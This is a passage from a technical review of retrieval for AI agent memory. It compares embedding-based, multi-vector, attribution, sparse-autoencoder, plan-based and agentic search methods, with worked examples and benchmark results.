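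The most informative comparison used Jina Embeddings v4, a model that can produce either one vector or many for the same text. After joint training on the benchmark, the multi-vector output had about twice the recall@2 of the single-vector output, and about 62% higher recall@100. Both outputs got worse as the number of options per category increased. Training improved the single-vector output considerably, but only to about the level the multi-vector output had reached without training.

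The experiment shows that training works much better with multi-vector scoring than with single vectors, even when the model, the data and the training run are the same. Agarwal and colleagues call this their strongest evidence for a fundamental difference in what the two kinds of representation can express, but their own discussion gives a reason to doubt that. With only two relevant products per query, five dimensions would in principle be enough to rank every product correctly, and Jina's single vectors have 2,048. The theorem about exponential size therefore does not apply to ANDOR.

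### Which parts of the argument apply to agent memory

The argument by Weller and colleagues fails for agent memory at its first step, which assumes that a user may want any set of entries. The entries that answer a question are usually related, so most of the 2.7 × 10³³ sets of ten will never be the answer to anything. An agent also doesn't need a search to return exactly the right set, separated from the other entries by a clear margin. It can retrieve ten entries to find the two it needs, and the language model can ignore the rest. Weller and colleagues have no theorem for searches that tolerate such errors.

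The second step is a proved theorem, but its requirements are very low for a store of ordinary size. A company would have more reason to worry about them if it kept the memories of millions of users in one index and searched them all at once for hundreds of entries, but a personal assistant normally searches only one user's history.

Encoders with thousands of dimensions still fail on requests that any reader would find easy. Training explains much of this failure. In the WordNet experiment by You and colleagues, a second stage of training greatly improved recall for distant matches without longer vectors. But on LIMIT and ANDOR, the same training data produced very different results depending on how the system scored its entries. A single vector per text can be enough to represent the right answer but still make that answer very hard to learn, so longer vectors are unlikely to help an agent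 as much as better training or a different scoring method.

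## Opacity and explaining why a memory was retrieved

Helmi's third complaint is that vector search gives no reason a person can check for returning one memory and not another. In the invented example, the dinner question retrieved the memory of the sister's satay but not the one about the peanut allergy. A user who asks why the satay came up could want to know any of four things.

| What the user may be asking | Answer for the satay message | Does a flat index provide it? |
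|---|---|---|
| Where did this come from? | A message the user wrote on 3 March | Yes, if the store keeps the source |
| Which parts of the texts raised the score? | Perhaps "satay" and "dinner" | No, this takes another method |
| What condition did it meet? | It had one of the three highest cosines | Yes, but the condition has no content |
| What change would have altered the ranking? | With k = 4, the allergy would have appeared too | Often, by running the search again |

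A flat index of original messages makes it easy to see where a memory came from, because the user can read the message itself. A summary written by a language model needs links to every message it draws on.

Changes are also easy to test. A developer can delete the sentence about the flight from the airline message, compute a new vector and see whether the allergy now ranks above the satay. The other scores stay the same. In a tree, the shortened message might end up on a different branch. This test shows whether the change works, but not why the original message scored as it did.

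### What the arithmetic leaves out

The calculation itself is fully visible. The satay message has the vector (3, 0, 4) and the question has (6, 2, 3), so the cosine is

(6×3 + 2×0 + 3×4) / (7×5) = 30/35 ≈ 0.86

In this example the three numbers stand for food, health and places, so 18 of the 30 points come from food and 12 from places. Real embeddings don't have such labels, and the score doesn't depend on them. Applying the same rotation to every vector would change the individual numbers but leave every inner product and cosine the same.

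In practice, the individual positions in a vector carry some meaning, but not enough to explain a search result. Park, Kim and Ko (2025) tested this in *Decoding Dense Embeddings* using SimLM, an encoder with 768 numbers per vector. For each position, they gave GPT-4.1 mini nine passages that scored highly on it and one that did not, and asked it to find the odd one out. It succeeded 46% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing.

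A flat index therefore has no way to translate its numbers into words or concepts. It also has no retrieval condition that refers to a memory's content, so any message can be among the three nearest if the others are farther away.

### Splitting a score into pairs of tokens

For an encoder that averages its token vectors, with m vectors qᵢ for the question and n vectors dⱼ for the entry, the inner product of the two averages is

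q · d = (1/mn) Σᵢ Σⱼ qᵢ · dⱼ

The score is then exactly the average of a table with one number for each pair of tokens. Cosine similarity also divides each number by the lengths of the two averaged vectors.

Take the question "cook dinner" and the entry "airline meal", with two invented numbers per token, for food and travel:

| | airline (0, 4) | meal (6, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| **cook (4, 0)** | 0 | 24 |
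| **dinner (4, 2)** | 8 | 24 |

The averages are (4, 1) and (3, 2), and their inner product is 4×3 + 1×2 = 14. The table's four cells add up to 56, so their mean is also 14. "Meal" accounts for 48 of the 56 points, or 86%, which looks like a good explanation.

The trouble is that these vectors describe each word alone. An encoder repeatedly adjusts each token's vector using the tokens around it, so that "bank" gets a different vector next to "river" than next to "loan". Suppose that in one such step, each token of the entry keeps three quarters of its vector and takes the remaining quarter from its neighbour:

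| | airline (1.5, 3) | meal (4.5, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| **cook (4, 0)** | 6 | 18 |
| **dinner (4, 2)** | 12 | 20 |

The total is still 56 and the score is still 14, but the share of "airline" has gone from 14% to 32%, only because it stands next to "meal". Someone who sees just the second table can't tell how much of the "airline" column comes from "meal". Real encoders mix their tokens many times and in more complicated ways, so the table splits the score among positions in the text, not among the words the user wrote. Some encoders use the final vector of a single token instead of an average, so they have no such table.

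### Tracing a score back through the encoder

Attribution methods try to undo this mixing by dividing the score among the original inputs, or among the token vectors at an earlier layer. Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, developed one for models that encode two texts and compare the results:

1. Choose a reference text r with no content, such as a row of padding tokens. Shift all embeddings so that the reference has the zero vector, and its score with any text is zero.
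2. Move from r to the real text a in N small steps. At each step, measure how much a tiny change in each input number i changes each number k of the embedding. The averages of these measurements form a matrix J.
3. The small changes add up to the whole embedding e(a), so Σᵢ Jₖᵢ (aᵢ − rᵢ) = eₖ(a).
4. Do the same for the other text b, and give each pair of input numbers the value

Aᵢⱼ = (aᵢ − rᵢ) · (Σₖ Jₖᵢ(a) Jₖⱼ(b)) · (bⱼ − rⱼ)

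5. Add up the values that belong to the same pair of tokens.

By step 3, all the values add up to Σₖ eₖ(a) eₖ(b), which is the score. Using a finite number of steps introduces a small error, which anyone can measure by comparing the sum with the score.

When Möller and colleagues attributed their best model's score to its ninth layer, 50 steps reduced the error to about 0.005. For the layers nearest the input, the error had not begun to settle after 2,500 steps. The accurate results that took few steps are therefore for layers where the token vectors have already mixed. Another model did better at the input, with an error of about 0.01.

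The earlier layers are more informative than the output. In one example, the word "poorly" reverses a sentence's meaning and lowers its similarity to another sentence. This effect is visible at intermediate layers but not in the table for the output, where 95% of the values across 1,000 sentence pairs are positive.

A short list of highlighted words may still mislead. Möller and colleagues found that the largest 5% of the pair values added up to 77% of the score on average, with a standard deviation of 133 percentage points. They had to include at least 78% of all pairs to bring that deviation below 5 points. They conclude that the method can show which pairs matter to a score "but not why".

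It also requires changes to the encoder, because the shift in step 1 alters its scores. After retraining, the best adjusted model's correlation with human similarity ratings was 85.9, compared with 87.6 for the best standard model. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (Opitz, Möller and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version that works on unmodified encoders but gives only approximate values. Both versions need about two backward passes for every number in the embedding, or about 2,000 for an embedding of 1,000 numbers.

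### Testing attributions against a known answer

An explanation can add up to the score and still be wrong, since both tables for "airline meal" pass that check. A stronger test uses a model whose scoring basis is known in advance. In *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models*, Vasileiou and Eberle (2024) trained an encoder to predict how many nouns two sentences have in common. A correct explanation of its predictions should highlight the pairs of matching nouns and little else.

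BiLRP passes the score back layer by layer and gives each neuron a share in proportion to its contribution. In a test that used cosine similarity to measure agreement with the expected pairs, BiLRP reached 0.81. A table computed directly from token embeddings, which highlighted matching words of every kind, reached 0.67. A more complicated method, based on second derivatives of the score, reached only 0.62.

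*Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (2020), which introduced BiLRP, used a similar test. A neural network learned to copy a hard-coded similarity function, and BiLRP's explanations matched the known explanation more closely than those of three simpler methods did.

However, counting shared nouns is much easier than judging whether an allergy is relevant to dinner. Ordinary sentence pairs had no known answer, so Vasileiou and Eberle added words back to an empty sentence in order of importance. The embedding approached the full sentence's embedding fastest with BiLRP's order. BiLRP therefore finds words that matter to the vector, but people may still not understand why those words matter. Opitz and colleagues conclude that no current method is guaranteed to be faithful, and recommend treating each one as a separate piece of evidence.

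### Splitting embeddings into named features

Words may be the wrong units for an explanation anyway. If a search matched "peanut allergy" to "dinner", a person would want to hear about dietary restrictions, a concept that neither text names. A sparse autoencoder looks for such concepts in the embeddings themselves. It is a small network that turns an embedding x into a much longer list of numbers h, sets all but the largest few to zero, and rebuilds the embedding from what remains:

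x ≈ b + h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + … + hₙwₙ

Each wᵢ is a learned direction, called a feature, and hᵢ measures how strongly the text activates it. A language model then reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and writes a label for it.

*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) used sparse autoencoders to extract labelled features from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small embeddings of about 425,000 astronomy and computer science abstracts. To test the labels, a second language model predicted from a label alone whether an unseen abstract would activate the feature. The typical correlation between its confidence and whether the feature activated was 0.85 to 0.98 for astronomy, depending on the autoencoder's size, but only 0.65 to 0.71 for computer science.

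They also found families of features in which one broad feature is active alongside several narrower ones that rarely occur with each other. Vectors in a flat store can therefore contain some hierarchy even though the index has none, which is relevant to Helmi's complaint about abstraction.

Features can also show what would have changed a ranking. O'Neill and colleagues removed one feature from a query, strengthened another, and searched again. A language model then compared the two lists of results and picked the changed features from five options. It chose correctly about 20% more often than when another model had rewritten the query in words, when both kinds of change kept the query equally close to the original. *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) filters unwanted concepts out of search results by setting single features to fixed values. *Tracing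 Query Expansion Effects through Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) compares the features of a query before and after expansion to see what the expansion changed.

An explanation by features usually lists those that are active in both the question and the memory. That list is not the whole score. The inner product of two rebuilt embeddings contains the terms

hᵢ(q) hⱼ(d) (wᵢ · wⱼ)

for every pair of features i and j, including pairs of different features, because their directions are not at right angles. There are also terms from b, and whatever the autoencoder failed to rebuild is missing altogether.

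Park and colleagues measured how much search quality is lost when embeddings are rebuilt. They searched 8.8 million web passages with SimLM's original embeddings and again with rebuilt ones. They scored both searches with MRR@10, which is 1 when a relevant passage ranks first for every query.

| | Original embeddings | About 32 active features | About 128 active features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search quality (MRR@10) | 0.411 | 0.328 | 0.371 |
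| Correlation with the original ranking | – | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Odd passage found by GPT-4.1 mini | 46% (single positions) | 86% | 76% |

Features are far easier to recognise than single positions in the vector. Allowing more features brings the rebuilt search closer to the real one but makes each feature harder to interpret. With 32 features, the explanation applies to a rebuilt search that is about 20% worse than the search that produced the results.

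Cai, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Xetrieval*, tested features on the original embeddings instead. When they removed the directions of the features that a question and a document shared, the similarity fell on all seven collections. Some of this drop is expected, because removing a feature from the document that the question also activates should make the two less similar. The comparison with an ordinary autoencoder is more informative. With the same number of features removed for each pair, removing those chosen by Xetrieval lowered the similarity more on average than removing those chosen by the autoencoder.

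Xetrieval uses small networks to estimate, from a document's embedding, the embeddings of its summary, its purpose and some matching questions and answers, and it gets its extra features from these estimates. For a question about Karl Marx's account of profit, this method produced the label "Surplus value and capitalist profit", while the ordinary autoencoder produced "Detailed explanations of concepts". However, the surplus-value feature was active only in the estimated embeddings, not in the passage's own. The more helpful label may therefore describe something that barely affected the search.

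### Scores that people can read directly

BM25 scores need no separate explanation because anyone can see which shared words produced them. For the gym question, the sign-up ranks first solely because it shares the word "gym", but it is still the wrong answer. Developers can use a readable score to see what to fix, but readability alone doesn't improve the search.

With multi-vector retrieval, an interface can highlight the matching tokens. In the "airline meal" example, both "cook" and "dinner" match "meal". Opitz and colleagues warn that these highlights can be misleading, because each token's vector already includes information from neighbouring tokens, as it does when the vectors are averaged.

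Another approach is to search by named features. Park and colleagues indexed the features of each passage and scored them with a formula like BM25's, so that the score is the sum of the shared features' contributions. This reached an MRR@10 of 0.368, about a tenth lower than SimLM's 0.411 but above BM25's 0.183, and the index took up 1.27 gigabytes instead of 26. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) also ranks documents by their features, in medical search, and trains the autoencoder to match queries with relevant documents as well as to rebuild embeddings. However, the features still come from an encoder, and their labels from a language model.

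### KITE and searches written as plans

None of these methods gives a condition that a memory had to meet to be retrieved. *KITE* (2026), a system from the company Memoket and three universities, searches by explicit conditions instead of embeddings.

When a conversation ends, GPT-4.1-mini rewrites it as short facts. Each fact must link to the messages that support it, and the system discards any fact without a valid link. The model also tags each fact with topics, people, objects, places, events and dates. The topics come from a controlled list that starts with 12 broad entries such as "health" and "travel". A new topic becomes permanent only after it appears in three sessions across at least two months, and the system merges topics that mean the same thing.

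When a question arrives, the model translates it into a plan that uses the same tags. For "Which gym am I a member of?", a plan could look like this:

- **Select:** facts
- **Where:** the topic is "gym membership" and the person is the user
- **Then:** sort by date, newest first, and keep five

The system checks that the plan is valid and runs it without any further use of the model. For each type of tag a, it has a list Pₐ[s] of all the facts with the tag s, and the candidates are

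C = ⋂ₐ ⋃ₛ Pₐ[s]

A memory must meet the plan's conditions of every type, but if the plan lists several tags of the same type, matching any one of them is enough. If both gym messages have the right topic, this plan returns the cancellation ahead of the sign-up.

By default, the system ranks candidates by fixed points: 3.0 for an exact topic match, 2.0 for an exact name match, 0.8 for a match with only a broad parent topic, and 0.5 for a person match. A developer can therefore see why a fact with the right topic and name ranks above one that only falls under "health". If nothing meets the conditions, the system loosens them in a fixed order. If it still finds nothing, it reports that there is no match, which top-k retrieval never does.

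The system runs a lexical search alongside the plan, to recover details that the tags miss. It merges the two rankings by scoring each fact as the sum of 1/(60 + r) over the rankings it appears in, where r is the fact's position in each ranking, counted from zero.

*KITE* compares several ways of searching the same stored facts, with the same limit on how much text the answering model receives. The figures are the share of questions answered correctly.

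| Search method | LoCoMo | LongMemEval-S |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 81.3% | 72.4% |
| Embeddings | 85.4% | 76.9% |
| BM25 and embeddings combined | 87.8% | 78.0% |
| KITE | 93.5% | 86.0% |

The plans account for only part of this lead. Without the lexical search, KITE scores 89.5% on LoCoMo, 1.7 points above the combination of BM25 and embeddings. The facts and tags were also designed for KITE's search, and GPT-4.1-mini wrote and graded the answers. Still, using readable ranking rules did not reduce accuracy in this test. With a neural reranker in place of the fixed points, KITE scored 92.8% on LoCoMo.

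### Whether plans only move the opacity

One objection is that a language model still makes unexplained decisions when it tags the facts and writes the plan. Suppose it tags the peanut allergy as "health" but not "food". A plan for the dinner question that searches only for "food" will then miss the allergy every time, and the plan doesn't explain why the model chose that tag.

KITE's accuracy depends heavily on these choices. When the system accepted every new topic immediately, related facts ended up under different labels, and accuracy on LoCoMo fell from 93.5% to 87.9%. KITE is also weak on LongMemEval-S questions about a user's preferences, which people often express indirectly. It answers 63.3% correctly, compared with 96.7% for the best of the other systems, though there are only 30 such questions.

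The search is repeatable only when the plan is fixed. For each question, the model writes three candidate plans, two of them with some randomness, so the same question can lead to different plans.

Helmi concedes a similar point about SHIMI, the tree of concepts meant to solve the problem. SHIMI uses a language model to generalise, compare and merge concepts, and this "dependency on opaque model behavior" makes some changes to the memory hard to audit or reproduce. Helmi estimates that adding one entry to a tree of a million takes about 35 calls to the model. The path a search takes through the tree is visible, and raters found SHIMI's results easier to interpret than those of vector search. But each step still depends on a similarity score, because the search follows a branch only if its summary is similar enough to the question.

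Tags and plans do move the opacity, as the objection says, but they also make errors easier to find and correct. A person who sees a peanut allergy tagged "health" but not "food" can add the missing tag, which corrects every later search that uses it. Nobody can make that correction by editing a number in the allergy's embedding. A plan also lets a developer check whether a missed fact was absent from the store, had the wrong tags, failed to meet the plan's conditions, or ranked too low. With plain vector search, the developer can check only whether the fact is in the store and how it ranked, unless they use one of the attribution or feature methods.

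When a system rewrites messages as facts, a fact can be wrong even if its link to the source is valid. KITE keeps short quotations from the original messages, which makes such errors easier to spot. A flat store of raw messages can't contain these errors because it doesn't rewrite anything.

### Whether explanations help people find errors

None of these studies gave people failed searches and measured whether an explanation helped them find the cause. Language models judged most of the feature labels, and *KITE* reports accuracy and recall but no test of people using its plans to diagnose faults. *Improving Neural Retrieval with Attribution-Guided Query Rewriting* (2026) uses explanations to rewrite queries automatically. It measures how much each query word contributes to the scores of the top results, then has a language model clarify the words that contribute little or negatively.

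In the closest test with people, Park and colleagues showed six graduate students in machine learning a query, two passages and the labelled features of all three, and asked them to predict which passage SimLM would rank higher. The students were right in 90% to 94% of cases. The study had no comparison group without the features, so some of this success may come from reading the passages.

One part of the test gives stronger evidence, because students who simply picked the more relevant passage would have been wrong. Each pair in this part contained an irrelevant passage that SimLM had ranked in its top 1,000 and a relevant one that it had not. The students were still right 92% of the time, so the features do seem to help people predict an encoder's mistakes. The students did not try to find the cause of a mistake, which is a different task.

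For the query "which pathogen depends on living cells", SimLM ranked a passage on immune responses near the top and left the correct passage, about viruses, out of the first 1,000. Park and colleagues attribute this failure to a feature about the immune system that the query shares with the wrong passage.

The listed activations don't clearly support this. The right passage shares two strong features with the query, one about pathogens and one about living. Multiplying the matching activations and summing the products gives 34.5 for the right passage and 29.4 for the wrong one. The wrong passage scores higher, at 37.2, only if two features with the same label but different feature numbers count as one. This check is rough because the listed activations are weighted by how rare each feature is and the real score has other terms. But it shows how easily a plausible feature label can be mistaken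 for the reason a passage was retrieved.

Some common errors in agent memory may be explainable without any of these methods. In Murshed's test of outdated facts, the versions differed mainly in their dates, so an explanation based on words or features would have revealed little.

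## Remedies that change the search and keep the flat store

A search that misses the peanut allergy can often be improved without reorganising the memory. Jetriever found most implied memories in a flat store by scoring the entries differently, and changes that need less computation fix other failures. This section lists the main changes, roughly in order of how much computation they need per question.

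| Remedy | Extra work when storing | Extra work per question | What it mainly improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters | Recording dates and sources | Almost none | Drift |
| Hybrid search | An index of words | Almost none | Drift, and opacity a little |
| Scoring by the best turn | One vector per turn | Almost none | Drift in long sessions |
| A better encoder | Encoding every entry again | Little | Abstraction, with suitable training |
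| Multi-vector search | One vector per token | Many more comparisons | Details hidden in long entries |
| Reranking | None | A model reads up to about 100 entries | Abstraction and drift, within the shortlist |
| Rewriting the question | Usually none | One or more language-model calls | Abstraction, if the model guesses the link |
| Search by the agent | Little or none | Several language-model calls | Drift, and opacity a little |

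### Filters on time, person and source

A filter removes entries before the search scores them. If the user asks in June which address they gave last month, a filter that keeps only entries from May removes 14 Mill Lane, however similar it is to the question. Most stores already record dates, so filtering by date adds almost no work.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Your Agent Opens the Chat App*, let the agent itself choose which dates to search. Their system, REFIND, searches unedited chat logs. In one LongMemEval question, dated 11 March 2023, the user asks whether they visited a museum with a friend two months ago. The closest match in wording is a visit to a science museum with a friend, but that was in October. The agent worked out that the question meant January, searched that month, found a museum visit that did not involve a friend, and answered no.

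A date filter can also remove the answer, since people often mention in March what they did in January. REFIND therefore instructs the model to search without dates first. Removing the filter lowered accuracy on 50 LongMemEval questions from 93.2% to 91.3%, a drop of about one question, which is less than the variation between runs.

Filtering by person is hard because the author of a message may not be the person it is about. The user wrote the message about the satay, so a filter on the author keeps it, although the sister loved the dish. The store would need a tag for whom each message is about, and in KITE a language model has to write such tags. No filter of this kind helps with abstraction, because neither the date nor the author of the airline message connects it to dinner.

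### Hybrid search and rank fusion

Hybrid search runs BM25 and a vector search side by side and merges the results. Adding up the raw scores works badly, because a cosine is never above 1 and a BM25 score can be much higher. Reciprocal rank fusion, which KITE uses to merge its two rankings, avoids this by using only each entry's position:

RRF(d) = Σᵢ 1 / (c + rᵢ(d))

Here rᵢ(d) is the position of entry d in ranking i, counted from one, and c is a constant, usually 60. A ranking adds nothing to the score of an entry it omits.

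Suppose the user of the invented memory asks, "Can I have the peanut noodles at the bar by the station?", and the encoder gives this question the same vector as the dinner question. In this example, BM25 ignores very common words and treats "noodle" and "noodles" as the same word. It finds three of the question's words in the satay message, one in the allergy message and none in the others.

| Entry | Position by cosine | Position by BM25 | Fused score |
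|---|---|---|---|
| The sister's satay (5) | 3 | 1 | 1/63 + 1/61 = 0.0323 |
| The peanut allergy (1) | 4 | 2 | 1/64 + 1/62 = 0.0318 |
| The omelette pan (8) | 1 | – | 1/61 = 0.0164 |
| Giving up meat (3) | 2 | – | 1/62 = 0.0161 |

The memory about the allergy rises from fourth to second, so it reaches the prompt with k = 3. But the memory about giving up meat drops to fourth and is left out, although it may also matter for the noodles.

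With c = 60, an entry ranked 61st in both lists scores 2/121, slightly more than the 1/61 for an entry that ranks first in one list and is missing from the other. Fusion therefore favours entries that both methods find, and can rank an entry low if only the encoder finds it. It also can't help with the original dinner question, which shares no useful word with any message.

The evidence for hybrid search is mixed. In *KITE*'s comparison, hybrid search beat embeddings alone by 2.4 points on LoCoMo, and Rasheed and Kabtoul's robot needed word matching to tell nearly identical observations apart. But when Li and colleagues varied only the search method behind REFIND, BM25 averaged 93.2% on the 50 questions, while embeddings and a hybrid each averaged 91.3%. These differences are small, but they don't suggest that an agent that can rephrase its own searches needs hybrid search.

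### Scoring a session by its best turn

Many systems retrieve whole sessions, and some represent each session by the average of its turns. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Basics*, argue that this hides the one turn that matters. With inner products, the score of an averaged vector is exactly the average of the turns' scores. Suppose the decisive turn scores 0.9 and every other turn in its session scores 0.2. With five turns, the session scores

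(0.9 + 4 × 0.2) / 5 = 0.34

and with twenty turns it scores

(0.9 + 19 × 0.2) / 20 = 0.235

A session on a related topic, in which every turn scores 0.3, ranks below the right session when the right session is short, but above it once the right session has more than seven turns, even though the decisive turn is the same.

Turn Isolation Retrieval replaces the average with the maximum. The score of a session c for a question u is

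S(c, u) = maxⱼ s(u, tⱼ)

where tⱼ are the session's turns and s is the similarity. The right session now scores 0.9 at any length. The table shows recall@3 for three methods that all use Contriever, an encoder from 2021. MemGAS is a more elaborate system that stores memories at several levels of detail.

| Benchmark | Contriever alone | MemGAS | Best turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | 50.0% | 56.9% | 69.4% |
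| LongMemEval-S | 71.1% | 78.5% | 77.2% |
| LongMemEval-M, the long version | 45.3% | 51.1% | 52.8% |

On LoCoMo, recall with averaging fell from about 44% for the shortest sessions to below 30% for the longest, while recall with best-turn scoring stayed roughly level. Two other encoders, also several years old, gained about as much or more from best-turn scoring. These results agree with the earlier LoCoMo comparison, in which best-turn scoring helped all six encoders tested.

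The answers improved less than the retrieval did. On LoCoMo, the share of answers that a GPT-4o judge marked correct rose from 40.3% to 43.4%. It reached 48.8% only when a language model also cut the retrieved sessions down to the relevant parts. This pruning shortens the final prompt, but the pruning model must first read the full sessions. On Long-MT-Bench+, the judge marked 64.2% of the complete system's answers correct, compared with 67.4% when the model read the whole history of about 19,000 tokens.

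The method needs a vector for every turn, or about 249 vectors per history on LongMemEval-S instead of 48. It makes results slightly easier to explain, since the system can show which turn caused a session to be retrieved. But a single misleading turn is enough to retrieve a whole session, and a long session has more turns that might mislead.

When Wu, Chen and colleagues combined the scores of a session's best few turns, retrieval got worse as they added more turns. REFIND adds up the BM25 scores of all turns in a session, but it fuses the resulting ranking with a ranking of single turns, so a single strong match still affects the result. Without the session ranking, REFIND scored 3.9 points lower, a difference of about two of the 50 questions.

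### Stronger encoders and written instructions

A new encoder is easy to install but requires encoding the whole store again, because vectors from different encoders are not comparable. This is a small job for one user with 115,000 tokens of history, but for a million such users it means processing 115 billion tokens.

Choosing the encoder is harder. *LMEB* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 encoders on 193 search tasks that cover past events, conversations, general knowledge, and tools or task experience. The best, a model with 9 billion parameters, averaged 61.4 out of 100 (nDCG@10). Larger models did not reliably score higher. A model with 435 million parameters scored 57.9, while the much larger Qwen3-Embedding-8B scored 55.9.

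Scores on a standard text-search leaderboard were not much better at predicting the memory scores, with a correlation of 0.27 overall and only 0.09 for conversations. Conversations were also the weakest category for 24 of the 30 encoders. A developer who picks the leaderboard's top model therefore has little reason to expect the best results on chat history.

Some encoders also accept an instruction in front of the question, such as "Find facts about the user that limit what they can eat." The instruction changes only the question's vector, so the store stays as it is. Zhao and colleagues compared six encoders with and without instructions and found that two improved with them, three got worse, and one hardly changed. Their instructions described each type of task in general terms. For an instruction as specific as the food example, a person or another model would have to identify that the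 question is about food restrictions.

The experiments on WordNet and on descriptions showed that suitable training can help encoders with abstraction. Training helps much less with facts that have changed, and it doesn't make an encoder's scores easier to explain.

### One vector per token

Multi-vector search stores a separate vector for each token, so a detail is not blended with the rest of its entry, which helped it on LIMIT. Its main drawback is storage. A LoCoMo turn averages 39 words, or roughly 50 tokens. At 128 numbers per token, a common setting for ColBERT, a turn needs 6,400 numbers, about six times as many as a single 1,024-number vector. The search also has to compare every token of the question with every token of each candidate.

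Matching tokens doesn't solve every kind of drift, as ColBERT's poor results on negation showed, and it gave no advantage on BRIGHT.

### Reranking a shortlist

A reranker can be added without changing the store. Zhao and colleagues used one encoder to retrieve up to 100 entries per question and gave the same shortlists to 13 rerankers. The encoder's own ranking scored 54.8 on average, and the rerankers scored from 59.1 to 68.7. For conversations, the best reranker raised the score from 50.8 to 66.4. A small reranker with 270 million active parameters averaged 63.2, higher than any of the 30 encoders.

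This is a large gain for a component that developers can add in front of the answering model, but the reranker has to read every candidate for every question. For 100 candidate turns of 50 tokens each, it reads 5,000 tokens plus 100 copies of the question.

A reranker cannot recover an entry that the first search missed, so recall after reranking N entries cannot be higher than the first search's recall@N. On LongMemEval-M, Turn Isolation Retrieval had a recall@3 of 52.8% and a recall@10 of 75.7%. A perfect reranker of the top ten sessions could therefore raise recall@3 to 75.7% at most.

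A longer shortlist raises the maximum achievable recall but takes more compute to score. Even a long shortlist may miss memories that are relevant only by implication, so Jetriever skips the shortlist and scores every exchange.

Rerankers handle negation better than most encoders, but most rerankers score one entry at a time. When one scores the message about 14 Mill Lane, its input doesn't include the later message about the move, so it cannot detect that the address is outdated. It also gives no reason for its scores.

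### Rewriting and splitting the question

The search can also use a text other than the one the user typed. In HyDE (hypothetical document embeddings), an early version of this from 2022, a language model writes a passage that might answer the question, and the system searches with that passage's vector. For "When did I change my diet?", the model might write, "I became a vegetarian last spring and stopped eating meat." The date is made up, but the sentence is closer to "I've given up meat" than the question is.

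The same method could backfire on the dinner question. A model that has not read the memory might write a recipe for mushroom omelette, which would bring the search even closer to the message about pans. The method would help only if the text it wrote mentioned allergies.

Splitting the query suits questions with several parts. Answering "Did I move before or after I left the gym?" takes two messages on different topics, and one vector for the whole question may be close to neither. A system can search for the move and the gym separately, then merge the results. Each part adds another search, and splitting the question usually takes a call to a language model.

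MemR³, a method from 2025, rewrites the question after a first search. A language model compares the retrieved memories with the question, works out what is still missing, and writes a new query for it. Wang and Dong (2026), in *MGRetrieval*, object that each new query goes through the same similarity search, which can make the same mistakes again. They propose to search by keywords that they call cues to the question's intent:

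1. When the system stores a memory, it extracts up to 30 keywords from it and records which memories contain each keyword. Names and other nouns count for more than adverbs or function words.
2. When a question arrives, it extracts keywords in the same way and keeps up to four that also occur in the memory.
3. It collects the memories that contain all of these keywords, then those that contain all but one, and so on down to single keywords. At each level, it starts with the smallest group.
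4. After each group, a language model updates its answer, keeps the useful memories and decides whether to stop. It reads at most four groups.

For "Am I still with Northside Gym?", the keywords are "Northside" and "gym". Only the sign-up contains both, so the model reads it first and might stop there with the wrong answer. If it continues, it also finds the cancellation in the group for "Northside".

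In the LoCoMo results with GPT-4o-mini, F1 measures the word overlap between an answer and the reference answer on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Method | F1, all questions | F1, questions that need several memories | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole dialogue in the prompt | 46.2 | 37.6 | 26,085 |
| Vector search, 20 memories | 44.4 | 38.5 | 2,033 |
| MemR³ | 45.9 | 38.7 | 6,563 |
| MGRetrieval | 49.0 | 32.1 | 2,756 |

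MGRetrieval has the highest average but does worst on questions that need several memories. Wang and Dong suggest that the model stops too early on these, as in the gym example. Part of MGRetrieval's lead comes from a final step that rewrites the answer in the required format. Without that step, its average is 46.9, only 2.5 points above vector search. F1 is sensitive to wording, so this step can raise the score of an answer that was already correct.

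Calling this "intent" also overstates what the method does, because a keyword has to occur in both the question and the memory. The dinner question shares no keyword with the eight messages, so there would be no group to search. MGRetrieval helps with drift, and its keyword groups make the results easy to trace, but it doesn't help with abstraction.

### Search run by the agent

A system can let the agent search repeatedly and learn from the results, rather than preparing one good query. Coding agents already work this way. They often use grep, which finds every line containing a given word or pattern, and then open the files that look useful.

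*Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026) compared grep with vector search on 116 LongMemEval questions, using ten combinations of a language model and a harness, the program that runs the model and passes it the search results. When the results went straight into the prompt, grep was more accurate in all ten, by 1.7 to 23.3 percentage points. When the harness saved the results to a file that the agent had to open, vector search was more accurate in five of the ten. With this change, GPT-5.4's accuracy with grep in OpenAI's Codex fell from 93.1% to 55.2%, although the search was the same.

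The ten wins are weaker evidence than they look. In the researchers' own harness, Chronos, the agent started with 15 results from a vector search even when it could use only grep afterwards. The files also contained a list of dated events extracted in advance, so the agent searched more than the raw history.

The paper's second experiment repeated the comparison with different amounts of irrelevant history. With the full history and results in the prompt, as before, vector search was ahead in five of nine combinations. Claude Opus 4.6 in Chronos scored 93.1% with grep and 83.6% with vectors in the first experiment, but 89.7% and 92.2% in the second. Sen and colleagues conclude that the harness can matter as much as the search method, and their results support that better than they support the claim that grep is generally superior.

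REFIND shows more clearly what repeated searching adds. The agent makes up to four rounds of BM25 searches and saves useful results as notes, and the model then writes the answer from those notes. Each result comes with the two turns before and after it, and the search skips sessions it has already returned. The table shows accuracy with GPT-5-mini on two small sets of questions, averaged over several runs.

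| Version | 50 questions, about 115,000 tokens each | 15 questions, about 500,000 tokens each |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93.2% | 89.3% |
| Only one search | 84.7% | 68.9% |
| Repeated searches that return single turns | 78.7% | 82.2% |
| Full system with embeddings instead of BM25 | 91.3% | 82.2% |

Repeating the search helped most on the longer histories. On the shorter ones, repeated searches that returned isolated turns did worse than a single search that also returned the neighbouring turns. A message such as "it was too far to go" is hard to understand without the one before it. In the smaller set, each question is worth 6.7 points, so the gap between BM25 and embeddings is about one question.

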